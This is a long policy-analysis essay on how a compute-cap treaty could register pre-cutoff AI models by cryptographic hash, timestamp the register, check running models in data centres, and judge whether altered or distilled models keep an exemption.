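A model's hash in practice identifies that one file, whereas Hong Kong's ivory licences recorded only how much the ivory weighed. If every developer handed over its models' hashes by the cutoff, an inspectorate could later tell whether a given model already existed then. This needs no new science, since cryptographers worked out the method in the early 1990s for documents such as laboratory notebooks and accounting records. It is harder to decide who should keep the register and how to compare it with the models that companies actually run.

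### Fingerprinting two terabytes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, returns 32 bytes. Two different files with the same hash are called a collision. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires that the function be easy to compute and that nobody be able to find a collision with any realistic amount of computing. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible files than 32-byte strings, but finding one for SHA-256 by trial would take about 2^128 (3 × 10^38) attempts.

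A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. A computer that reads and hashes 1 gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes to produce the model's 32-byte hash. Changing one bit of one weight gives an entirely different hash.

A developer who trained another model after the cutoff would need about 2^256 attempts, or 10^77, to make its hash match an entry already in the register. Even at one operation per attempt, the cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents from the MIRI draft would need about 10^57 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Training can't shorten the search, because a file's hash doesn't show how to adjust the weights to get closer to the target. A developer who planned the swap before registering could vary both files, but would still need at least 2^128 attempts to find two with the same hash.

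Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) note in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that "a hash value must follow its associated document in time". Nobody can register a number first and build a model to fit it later, so an entry of 32 random bytes can't be used to backdate a future model.

A hash depends on every byte, so saving the same weights in a different order changes the hash, and an honest developer could fail the check. The register therefore has to prescribe a format. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal to the body that sets internet standards, does this by hashing a model's blocks of weights in one fixed order. The register should also cover the program that runs the weights. Otherwise, on the day of the check, a developer could supply new conversion software containing part of a newer model, and the hash of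 the weights would not reveal it.

### Hash trees and salted commitments

If the developer registers a single hash of the whole file, an inspector must read the entire file to check any part of the model. A hash tree avoids this. The developer cuts the 2-terabyte file into two million pieces of 1 megabyte and hashes each piece. A program then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this on the results. After 21 rounds one hash is left, called the root, which the developer registers.

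To prove that a piece belongs to the registered model, the developer hands over the piece and the 21 hashes that were combined with its own on the way to the root, 672 bytes in all. The inspector repeats the 21 steps and compares the result with the root. Bayer and colleagues compare this to a tournament in which each player proves they took part by remembering a short list of opponents. The number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of pieces, so doubling the size of a model adds only one hash to the proof. Several machines can also hash different pieces at once, which shortens the half hour.

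The same construction can combine the roots of all the models in the register into one 32-byte value. For a hundred models, this takes seven more rounds. Adding, removing or altering an entry later changes the combined value.

A developer can commit to a file by publishing its hash and keeping the file secret. The hash fixes the file's contents, and nobody can recover the weights from it. But anyone with a candidate file can check whether its hash was published, so a thief with a leaked copy could confirm that it was genuine. If the developer hashes short facts, such as a model's name or its training compute, an outsider could discover them by hashing every plausible value until one matched.

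The remedy is a salt, a random string that the developer joins to the file before hashing and keeps secret. To open the commitment, the developer gives the inspector the file and the salt, and the inspector recomputes the hash. The salt doesn't make it easier to substitute another file later, because a different file and salt with the same hash would be a collision. But a developer who loses the salt cannot prove that the entry is theirs, even if they still have the right weights.

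### Who vouches for the date

A hash carries no date, so somebody has to record when it arrived. In the simplest scheme that Haber and Stornetta describe, the owner sends the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result digitally, and sends it back. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set a common format for these requests and replies in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, known as RFC 3161. They describe the service as a trusted third party that provides evidence that data existed before a particular time. They also allow an organization to run such a service for its own purposes, but under a compute cap a timestamp from the developer's own service would be worthless, because the developer would be vouching for itself.

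Even an outside service could sign a false date as a favour. Haber and Stornetta propose two defences that each remove the need to trust the service.

In the linking scheme, each certificate includes data from the one before it. Certificate 501, for example, contains the hash submitted for certificate 500. To insert a model between the two a year later, the service would have to alter certificates that other clients already hold. A suspicious inspector can ask those clients for their certificates and follow the chain in either direction, so the only possible fraud is a chain of false certificates longer than any inspector would follow. The scheme dates a file only to the interval between the registrations before and after it, so it works best when many files are registered, and a hundred models would be too few on their own.

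In the other scheme, the file's hash effectively picks at random which members of a large group must witness it. If a fraction *p* of the members is dishonest and each stamp needs *k* witnesses, a cheat must try about (1/*p*)^*k* files to find one whose witnesses are all dishonest. With half the members dishonest and 100 witnesses, that is about 10^30 files. With 90 percent dishonest, about 660 witnesses give the same protection. Haber and Stornetta add that in practice the file must also be a plausible document. This requirement adds less protection for AI models, because tiny changes to the weights leave a working model, so the number of witnesses should be high enough without it.

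A treaty could use a simpler method, since only one date matters. Every member state could sign the root of the whole register on the day of the cutoff and keep a copy. Bayer and colleagues suggest printing such roots in newspaper advertisements, which many libraries keep on microfilm. However, a newspaper dates the root only to the day, and the cluster above performs about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a day, more than eight times the cap in the MIRI draft. The signatures should therefore record the hour.

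A timestamp proves that a document existed by a given date. As Haber and Stornetta point out, any amount of time may pass between making a document and stamping it, so a stamp is evidence only that nobody has backdated the document.

### Why a later model fails the check

The case for a register depends on four premises: the hash function is sound, the clock is trustworthy, the register closes at the cutoff, and only registered weights are exempt from the cap.

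If a model's training ended a month after the cutoff, its file did not exist when the register closed, so nobody could have hashed it by then. If the hash function is sound, the model's hash differs from every entry. If the clock is trustworthy and the register has closed, nobody can add a backdated entry. The model is therefore not on the register, and by the last premise it is not exempt. To claim the exemption, its owner would have to argue that it is an altered copy of a registered model or an old model that missed registration.

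The first premise becomes less reliable with age. Bayer and colleagues gave MD4 as an example of a hash function that seemed reasonably secure in 1992, but cryptographers found collisions in it within a few years. A cap might have to last for decades. Old entries can remain valid if someone renews them before the old hash function fails. The 1991 paper suggested renewing an entry by stamping its old certificate again, but Bayer and colleagues found that this was a mistake, because once the old hash function fails, a cheat could fit a different document to that certificate. The new stamp has to cover the document and the certificate together.

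Renewing a register of models means hashing every file again with a newer function while the old one is still secure, with an inspector present to confirm that both hashes come from the same file. This takes half an hour per model, but somebody must still have the file. A developer that has gone bankrupt or deleted an old model would lose the entry.

The timestamp relies on people who are hard to corrupt all at once, which is a good reason to involve rival states. It also relies on the records surviving. Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, note that the security of their scheme depends on certain hash values being reliably available, as well as on the hash function. If only one government office held a register's root hash, whoever controlled that office could replace it.

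Closing the register on time is the easiest premise to satisfy and the easiest to concede. Registering models doesn't need the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for chips, which officials have to find and count. One machine could hash a hundred models of 2 terabytes in about 56 hours, and each developer would hash only its own. A run that was still going at the cutoff might have left a thousand checkpoints of that size. Hashing them would take one machine 23 days or a hundred machines less than six hours, and one root could cover them all. The treaty can require the hashes by the cutoff and allow months for the accompanying descriptions. Cautious developers could have their files timestamped weeks earlier without revealing their contents.

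The last premise is a legal choice that is harsh on an honest developer who misses the deadline. The inspectorate can make it less harsh for models with public weights by downloading and registering them itself. Whoever grants any other exception must decide from evidence other than registration that the model was trained before the cutoff.

### What the hash does not show

A file's hash doesn't show whether the file is a model, how much compute it took to train, or what it can do. If one 2-terabyte file held random noise, another a checkpoint from a run that had only just begun, and a third a finished model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, their 32-byte hashes would look equally random. A hash also doesn't show who trained the model, so a company could register weights that it had stolen.

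Registering noise doesn't weaken the dating argument, because no later model will match it and its owner gains nothing from the entry. But enforcing a cap requires more than dates. Governments will want to know how many powerful models are exempt, and an inspector who knows nothing about a registered file will struggle to judge a claim that some stronger model is only a fine-tuned version of it. Three additions to the bare hash could help.

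The developer could deposit a complete copy in escrow, with a custodian who keeps it sealed until agreed conditions arise. Haber and Stornetta considered such a "digital safety-deposit box" for documents and rejected it because it exposes the contents, takes too much storage and transmission, relies on the custodian not to lose or damage the copy, and doesn't stop the custodian from lying about the date. For a register of models, the published root establishes the date, and storage is a small problem, since a hundred models of 2 terabytes each would fit on a few dozen ordinary hard drives. Secrecy is a much bigger problem, because a vault holding the weights of every leading model would be one of the most valuable targets for theft in the world. Developers could encrypt the copies and keep the keys, but then the inspectorate would depend on them to open anything. Splitting each key between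 the developer and the inspectorate would prevent either from opening a copy alone, but the copy would be lost if either half disappeared.

A lighter version leaves the file with the developer and uses the hash tree to check that it is still there. The inspectorate picks 500 of the two million pieces at random, and the developer returns them with their proofs. If 1 percent of the file were missing, the developer would have only a 0.7 percent chance of returning all 500. The check exposes 500 megabytes of the weights, and it doesn't show that the file is a model, since a file of noise would also pass.

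The inspectorate could check whether entries are real models by opening a random sample in full, drawn after the register has closed. If 10 of 100 entries were false, opening 20 would have about a 90 percent chance of exposing at least one. If only one were false, the chance would be 20 percent. Sampling therefore deters large-scale padding but is weak against a single false entry. With so few models, opening all of them may be simpler.

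The most informative addition is to evaluate each model when its developer registers it. Inspectors would hash the file, run it in a sealed facility and record how it performs on a set of tests. This shows that the file works and gives later inspectors a baseline. If a model registered as mediocre solved much harder problems years later, that would call for an explanation. But the results only set a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better instructions or tools may bring out abilities that the tests missed. They are also a poor guide to training compute, since better methods can produce the same ability with fewer FLOP.

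| Evidence at registration | File existed by the cutoff | File is a working model | What the model can do | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash alone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hash and sealed copy | Yes | Once someone opens the copy | Once someone tests the copy | No |
| Hash and random opening | Yes | For the opened entries | No | No |
| Hash and evaluation | Yes | Yes | A minimum | A rough guess |

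### National registries and the secrecy of entries

Writers on domestic regulation have already proposed registries of AI models, for purposes other than proving when a model was trained. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each government keep a database of the most advanced models, comparable to the US Food and Drug Administration's registers of medical devices. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Companies that use other firms' models would have to check that those models were registered, and developers who failed to comply would be fined a share of their annual turnover.

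Much of this would suit a compute cap, especially the duty on users, which leaves an unregistered model with few lawful customers. The summary's list of what an entry should contain includes the number of parameters, the compute used in training and afterwards, the training data and the results of evaluations, none of which a hash shows. The list does not include a hash or anything else that would identify the weights. An official could learn from the register that a company had a model of a certain size, but not whether the file on the company's servers was that model.

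McKernon and colleagues designed their proposal for future models, while an exemption would apply to existing ones. They set the threshold above the generation of models in use when they wrote, to spare developers the paperwork, and would let developers keep full records for only the most capable members of a model family. A cap would need an entry for every existing model above the limit, including models that companies use only internally, which a duty to register before public release does not cover.

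McKernon and colleagues recommend that the registry be confidential, within practical limits. A public registry would make false entries easier to catch, because anyone who has downloaded a model could check its entry, and rival companies would have a motive to look for oddities. But it would also reveal how many unreleased models each company has, and perhaps their names and sizes. A confidential registry protects these secrets but requires outsiders to trust the officials who keep it. That is a serious weakness in a treaty between rivals, because each government might be tempted to accept false entries from its own companies.

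Hidden commitments let developers register models without revealing their details. Developers publish salted hashes at the cutoff, and the member states sign the root. If an inspector later challenges a particular model, the developer opens only that entry. Outsiders learn only the number of commitments, which means little because developers may submit as many as they like. Nobody can check the entries in advance, so false or empty ones go unnoticed until an inspector challenges them, and a dispute may begin years after the people who made the entry have left.

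The two can also be combined, with national officials holding the readable entries and the commitments to them made public. If an official later changed an entry, it would no longer match its commitment. This would fit the yearly disclosures in the MIRI draft, which exclude weights and algorithms, because a salted hash reveals neither.

### Checking the model that is running

A register is useful only if someone compares it with the models in use. An inspector can easily check a file on a disk by hashing it and looking for the hash in the register. Checking a data center is harder because thousands of chips may be serving customers with weights that differ from the file the developer gives the inspector.

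The most detailed design for this problem is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty. It assumes that the data center's owner and the inspectorate belong to states hostile to each other, each with excellent hackers. Its example rules require developers to register commitments to all their checkpoints with an independent body and to run only models on an approved list, even for internal use.

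Network taps sit on the cables that connect groups of AI chips to the outside. They hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectorate, while the owner keeps the traffic. Later the inspectorate picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The data goes into a sealed room inside the owner's facility, which holds three sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party. Each set checks that the data matches the hashes, that the declared model gives the recorded answer when run on the recorded request, and that the model is on the list. A short verdict leaves the room only if all three sets agree.

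An operator who had used an unlisted model would have to name a listed one, and rerunning the listed model should produce different answers. If 1 percent of the answers came from an unlisted model, an inspectorate that replayed 300 answers at random would have about a 5 percent chance of finding none of them. Cankaya argues that a state that wants to cheat in secret cannot risk being caught even once, so sampling can deter it without replaying every answer.

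Two similar models may give the same answer to a simple request, so Cankaya suggests also recording hashes of the model's intermediate calculations. The replay must also be exact, but different types of chips can round numbers differently. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that gets bit-for-bit identical results on several Nvidia chips by fixing the order of operations. A hardware fault could still cause a mismatch, so the two sides would need to agree on how to tell a fault from a violation.

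No one has built the whole system. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and lists several gaps. Engineers have yet to test the mutually checking taps against attackers, and nobody has sold a tap with the required hashing hardware. It is also unclear what share of a data center's traffic the owner could explain, and secure installation remains an open problem. The system is meant to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors and take weeks or months to install.

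A quicker method is to use the chips running the model to verify its weights. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that hides its contents from the machine's owner and can sign statements about the software inside with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses this to build a test environment in which regulators can observe AI systems. The software hashes the weights once per run and, for each answer, signs a record linking the weights, the request and the answer. A regulator checks the signature and compares the hash of the weights with the expected one, which could come from a register.

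This part of the design exists as a working prototype, which Duddu and colleagues ran on Intel processors and Nvidia H100 chips with openly available models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of the model in the example above. Their additions increased running time by less than 1 percent, on top of the increase of up to 7 percent that earlier studies measured for the protected area itself. The experiments tested whether the system blocked forbidden actions by AI agents and how much it slowed the agents down, but not whether it stopped an operator from swapping in another model.

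The two designs rest on different assumptions about whom an inspectorate can trust. KNOX relies on the chip manufacturer, and Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, though they cite recent work that used such access to extract secrets from protected areas. Under a treaty, the suspect owns the building and the machines. Cankaya therefore doubts that rival states will ever trust one another's chips, and relies instead on guards, simple optical parts and computers that check each other. The signed answers may be good enough for a national regulator dealing with domestic companies, but on their own they probably are not enough between the United States and China.

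Sharif proposes extending signed answers to ordinary commercial services. Each reply would carry a signature covering the hash of the model's weights, so any customer could look the model up in a register. The provider holds the signing key, so without the hardware evidence that the proposal also includes, the signature shows only which model the provider claims to have used. According to Sharif, no commercial service signed its answers in this way as of March 2026. Sharif, who works at a security company, is the proposal's only author, and the draft expired on 2 October 2026 under the six-month limit for such drafts.

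All these checks apply only to chips the inspectorate knows about. An operator who keeps a cluster off the chip register can run any model there, and a register of models will not reveal it.

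## When an altered model still counts as the registered one

Companies rarely keep running a model exactly as they first saved it. They shrink it to save memory, convert it for other chips, or train it further to correct faults. Each change gives the file a new hash, so an honest developer's updated model fails the check against the register just as a new model would. A dishonest developer can therefore plausibly claim that a new model is an old one, slightly changed. To judge such claims, the inspectorate needs a rule for how much a grandfathered model may change and a way to find out whether a model descends from the registered one.

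### Six kinds of altered model

A derivative is a model made by altering an earlier model or by training a new one to learn from it. The exemption protects training that took place before the cutoff, so a derivative should keep the exemption only if it adds little training of its own.

| Kind | What it is | Should it keep the exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same weights, saved in the register's format | Yes, because the hash matches |
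| Compressed copy | The same weights with fewer bits each (quantization) or with the least useful ones removed (pruning) | Yes, if no training followed |
| Fine-tuned model | The old weights after further training | Yes, up to a fixed allowance of compute |
| Merged model | The average of two or more models' weights | Only if every parent is exempt and their later training, added together, fits the allowance |
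| Expanded model | A larger model that starts from the old weights | Only if the training after the enlargement fits the allowance |
| Distilled model | A separate model trained on the old model's outputs | No, its own training must stay under the cap |

A compressed copy is easy to check, because an inspector can run the declared conversion on the registered file and compare the result's hash with the copy's. But pruning is often only a first step. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning the larger Llama 3.1-8B and then training what remained. Any training after pruning has to count toward the cap like other training.

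Merging models takes almost no compute, but the merged model combines the training of all its parents. If a developer could average an old model with an unregistered new one and call the result old, the exemption would cover the new one too.

Expansion reuses old weights in a bigger model. *FNF* (2026), a paper on recognizing copied models, cites SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers expanded Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48. Layers are the successive stages of a model's calculation. A model enlarged this way usually needs more training before it works well.

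A distilled model may share no weights with its teacher, even if everything it learned came from an exempt model. Under the MIRI draft, the distilled model would need no exemption if its training run used 5 × 10^23 FLOP, but it would be illegal if the run used 5 × 10^24.

### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random weights, and traces of them persist. Each layer contains thousands of numbered units, each with its own row of weights. Training adjusts the rows but does not reorder the units. If one model descends from another, unit 57 in the first should still resemble unit 57 in the second. If the two were trained from different random weights, the closest match to unit 57 could be anywhere in the layer.

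*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. A program pairs the units of two models by similarity and measures how closely the pairing follows the original numbering. It then computes a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well by chance. An inspector who accepts descent only when the p-value is below one in a million will wrongly accept about one in a million unrelated models.

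Zhu and colleagues compared 21 public models that share an architecture (the arrangement of layers and units) but came from six separate starts. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the test gave extremely small p-values for all of them. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of words), 37.5 percent of the number originally used to train its ancestor, Llama 2.

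This test assumes that both models have the same architecture and that nobody has renumbered the units. Zhu and colleagues designed another for cases where either assumption fails. In many models each unit has two rows of weights whose outputs multiply together, so anyone who moves one row has to move the other. The program pairs the units of the two models twice, once by each kind of row, and checks whether the pairings agree. The result is not an exact p-value, but it behaved like one for the 141 unrelated model pairs and was tiny for every related pair. It also showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had kept in the smaller model. When the researchers replaced single blocks of a fine-tuned model with new ones trained to imitate them, the test still detected that the replacements were related.

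Another test compared two models trained on the same data that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The lowest of sixteen p-values, taken at four stages of training, was 0.027. This is about what chance would produce, but an inspector using the common threshold of 0.05 would have declared the two models related. The threshold for a treaty should be far stricter.

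*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, by Zhang and Goldstein (2025), compares the tables in which two models store a row of weights for each token. The method computes the rotation that best aligns the two tables. If the models are related, the tables should need almost no rotation. The method made no errors on a benchmark of models with known ancestry. Four earlier methods detected between 37.4 and 99.2 percent of related pairs when their thresholds were set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs. Zhang and Goldstein say that their method still works after trillions of tokens of further training, but that some rearrangements of the weights might go undetected.

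A false-match rate of 1 percent may be tolerable if the developer names the parent and the inspectorate makes a single comparison. If the inspectorate instead searches a register of 100 models for a parent, an unrelated model has about a 63 percent chance of matching at least one, assuming the errors are independent.

Even a correct match doesn't show how two models are related. Zhu and colleagues cannot distinguish a parent and child from two siblings with a common ancestor. Like Zhang and Goldstein, they also count two models as related if they started from the same random weights, even if each then went through a separate full training run.

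### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

A public dispute in 2025 shows how hard it can be to settle, from weights alone, whether one model was derived from another. According to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June. This mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. Four days after the release, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller model by Alibaba.

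Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the accusation in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. For each layer of a model, they calculated how widely the weights vary in four matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. This gives each model four profiles running from the first layer to the last. The profiles of Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match, while most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Known derivatives kept the profiles of the models they came from, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had built from an ordinary one. The accusers also pointed to a Qwen team copyright notice in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the technology outlet TMTPost.

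Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the charge on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes its statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab acknowledged using open-source code, which it said it had licensed and marked properly. The same article notes that the accusers' analysis had disappeared from GitHub.

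The copyright notice is weak evidence, since it shows only that Huawei reused code. The 0.927 correlation is more interesting. The accusers' method classified 99.6 percent of cases correctly in Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark. But in *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found that it couldn't cleanly separate independently trained models from models of different sizes in the same series. In their comparison of more than 110 pairs, true derivatives scored high, but many other scores overlapped. They rescaled the scores, so their results don't show how unusual 0.927 is. Yoon and colleagues themselves found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which includes models that Alibaba trained separately.

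The accusers argue that their fingerprint survives even the 13 trillion tokens of training that Huawei reported for Pangu, but Pangu is evidence of this only if it descends from Qwen. The correlation is good reason for suspicion but does not prove descent. Comparing individual units would be a stronger test, and Huawei could offer checkpoints from early in the run, when a model trained from scratch would still be close to random.

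Whether the model started from random weights or Qwen's would matter less under a compute cap than it does for copyright. If Huawei's figure is right, the model went through a very long training run either way. If that run had taken place after a cutoff, starting from an exempt model would not excuse it.

### Family trees and watermarks

Researchers have also tried to reconstruct whole families of models instead of comparing two at a time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models with public weights, reports that others have recovered family trees from weights alone. Doing this for every model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, would take millions of comparisons. A register of 100 models has only 4,950 pairs, so the amount of computation would not be the obstacle.

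The other gaps listed by Casper and colleagues matter more for a cap. Existing methods mostly assume that each model has one parent, so they don't handle merged models. Researchers have largely neglected distillation between different architectures, and they cannot yet measure how much each of several parents contributed to a model. They also need more robust methods for cases where someone is hiding a model's origin. Casper and colleagues give no error rates for the family trees.

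A watermark is a mark that a developer adds to recognize a model later. Some watermarks alter how the program running the model picks words, and anyone who runs the model can switch them off. Others are in the weights, as a faint pattern of noise or an odd response to a particular prompt. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which watermarks meant to identify a model's text became undetectable after quantization, pruning, merging or fine-tuning. Some marks in the weights are much more durable, but distillation or a combination of changes can still remove them. None of the documentation that Casper and colleagues reviewed for ten popular models from 2025 mentions provenance measures of this kind as a safety technique, although some developers may use them without saying so.

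Even a permanent watermark would be poor evidence that a model derives from a registered one. Watermarks help owners find stolen copies because a thief doesn't want the mark there. A developer passing off a new model as an old one would want it to carry the old mark, and would already know how to add it. A watermark could work only if the inspectorate added it to the registered weights at the cutoff and kept the method secret, which would mean altering every model on the register.

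### Tests that need only a model's outputs

Inspectors may be able to query a model without having access to its weights, but simply comparing its answers with the registered model's is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than two unrelated models' predictions did, even though Code Llama descends from Llama 2.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the order of the training data instead. Language models remember recent training examples a little better than earlier ones, but don't forget the earlier ones completely. Developers usually shuffle their data, so each run has its own order. The tester takes passages from the registered model's training data, measures how probable the suspect model finds each one, and checks whether passages seen later in the registered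 model's training tend to be more probable. An unrelated model should show no such trend, even if it was trained on the same passages in a different order.

The trend is slight, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried it on more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion weights, all versions of Pythia and OLMo, two open model families whose training data is public. The p-value was at most about 10^-8 in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged.

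One test of how long the trace lasts checked whether finished OLMo models still reflected the order of the data in their first training pass. After a further 544 billion tokens of training, the p-value was below 10^-10 with 64 million tokens of queries. In another version, after 2.3 trillion further tokens, it was below 10^-4 with 256 million. The trace therefore fades slowly enough to outlast most fine-tuning.

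The test also revealed a false record. One Pythia model was documented as trained on deduplicated data, but the order of the data matched the version with duplicates (p = 10^-60). This was probably an innocent mistake, but an inspectorate would want to find such discrepancies.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to tell whether someone had used a particular model to write a text, without querying the model. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another needed only a few hundred, but the tester had to repeat the last part of the training run on reshuffled data. In experiments with very small models, this second method stopped working once the model had been fine-tuned on about 1 percent as much data as it was originally trained on.

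All of these methods need the registered model's training data in its original order. Companies may refuse to disclose it for commercial or copyright reasons, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using the relative order of a harmless subset, such as Wikipedia articles. Developers would have to commit to that order by the cutoff, because an inspector can't trust a list that a developer produces during a dispute.

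### Why a true descendant may still break the cap

Suppose a company takes a registered model that took 10^26 FLOP to train and trains it for a further 3.75 × 10^25 FLOP after the cutoff. Llemma received proportionally as much further training, and Zhu and colleagues' test would probably still correctly identify the result as a descendant. But the new run is 37 times the MIRI draft's cap and 375 times its limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training.

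The more later training a descent test can withstand, the less we can infer from a positive result about how much has taken place. This durability is useful in a copyright case but a drawback here. Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring the change. They compare the directions in which weight matrices act, and report that this distinguishes derivatives of one base model by the amount of data and the method used in later training. Distinguishing known cases is still far from estimating the FLOP used to alter an unknown model.

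A developer with a backdated model also claims descent and would benefit from a false match, whereas someone accused of copying a model in a copyright dispute denies descent. Researchers studying copying therefore check whether their tests still detect descent when a model has been disguised. Their published error rates describe unrelated models that happen to look alike, so they don't cover a developer who holds both models and wants them to look alike.

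The tests are therefore much better at refuting a claim than at confirming one. If a company says that a model is its registered one with a little fine-tuning, and the tests show no relation between the two, that is strong evidence against the claim. If the tests do show a relation, the inspectorate still has to find out how much further training the model received.

### Declaring every change and its compute

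The inspectorate could require a developer to declare each change to an exempt model before using the changed version. The declaration would contain the hashes of the old and new versions, the kind of change, the data and settings, and the FLOP used. These records would link each version to a registered model. Inspectors could replay a sample of the declared changes, and any version without a documented link would lose the exemption.

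The allowance should apply to the total training added across a model's lineage, not to each run. Suppose a company fine-tunes a registered model with 4 × 10^22 FLOP in March and trains the result for another 3 × 10^22 FLOP in June. Another team fine-tunes the same registered model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the company merges the two resulting models. Each run is below 10^23 FLOP, but the merged model contains 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP of new training. If the limit applied only to single runs, a company could add training indefinitely by repeating these steps.

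Existing proposals for when a derivative becomes a new model would be far too generous for a cap. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) studied measures that use training compute to decide which models need closer scrutiny: the European AI Act, an American executive order revoked in January 2025, and SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill. They worry that developers could use fine-tuning, distillation or expansion to obtain a stronger model without crossing the threshold. They recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because at about that level they found a small but statistically significant performance gain of around 2 percent.

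| Rule | Further training before a model of 10^26 FLOP is treated differently | Multiple of a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^23 FLOP | 0.1 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 15 |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 30 |
| European guidelines, for changes by another company | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 33 |

The three larger figures are reasonable for deciding who must file a safety report. But under a cap, they would let the owners of the largest old models do runs that nobody else could, so a fixed number of FLOP is safer than a percentage.

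Declarations would be a burden for models with public weights, because thousands of people modify them. A treaty could exempt small changes, as long as the next person to make a larger one declares all the compute used since the registered version. This would be hard to enforce if people had lost track of the earlier steps, so a cautious rule would add a standard amount of compute for each gap in the record. A developer who declares a change but understates its compute is a harder problem, because neither the hashes nor a descent test would reveal the understatement.

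### Counting the compute of a model's ancestors

A stricter rule would add up the compute of a model's own training run, the runs of every model that supplied its weights or training data, and the runs of all those models' ancestors, counting each run once. A student model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on the outputs of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would have a total of 1.005 × 10^26 FLOP and would break the cap.

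The argument for this rule is that a cap uses compute as a proxy for ability, and a model can acquire ability from another without repeating the training. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for the possibility that such reuse cuts the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They estimate that expansion saves between 20 and 76 percent, so an expanded model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP might match one that took up to 3.75 × 10^24 FLOP from scratch. If a cap took no account of ancestry, the owners of powerful old models could pass on much of their advantage to a series of lawful new ones.

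But taken literally, the rule would end the exemption for every altered model. A grandfathered model already exceeds the cap, so a security repair using 10^20 FLOP would produce an illegal derivative. The rule would therefore have to allow the declared changes described above and apply only to other new models.

If a model inherits the compute of every model whose text it learned from, it would inherit as much from ten sentences as from ten billion. People now publish so much text written with AI help that almost anyone who trains on recent web pages would inherit the compute of the largest models. One remedy is to choose a starting date before such text became common and count no inherited compute for data that provably existed by then. Developers could prove the age of their data with timestamped archives, but they would have to leave out newer data or account for its origin.

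A more proportionate rule would add only the compute that distillation saved, rather than all the compute used to train the model's ancestors. If a distilled model's compute counted tenfold, the student above would total 5 × 10^24 FLOP, still over the cap, while a run of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would be lawful. The factor of ten is a rough upper estimate, though. Pistillo and Villalobos note that such figures come from experiments not designed to measure savings, and a fixed factor would overstate the saving for a developer who used only a few of the teacher's outputs.

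Either version depends on records of the training data, because the tests can't replace them. Zhu and colleagues deliberately treat a distilled model as independent of its teacher if the two had separate random starts. The exemption gives owners of exempt models a reason to show that a new version descends from the old one, while inheritance gives developers of new models a reason to hide any descent from a large one. An inspectorate that enforced both rules would need tests that can detect both false resemblance and disguised descent, and researchers have so far concentrated on disguise.

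## Checking the record of a training run

If a developer understates the compute it used to fine-tune an old model, neither hashes nor descent tests will reveal it. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, trace the difficulty to how models are made. Rebuilding an ordinary program from its source code often produces an identical file, so programmers can check where the program came from by comparing hashes. Nobody can yet do this with a large model, because repeating the training gives slightly different weights. A matching hash therefore shows that a file hasn't changed, but the inspectorate needs a record of the run to find out how the owner produced it.

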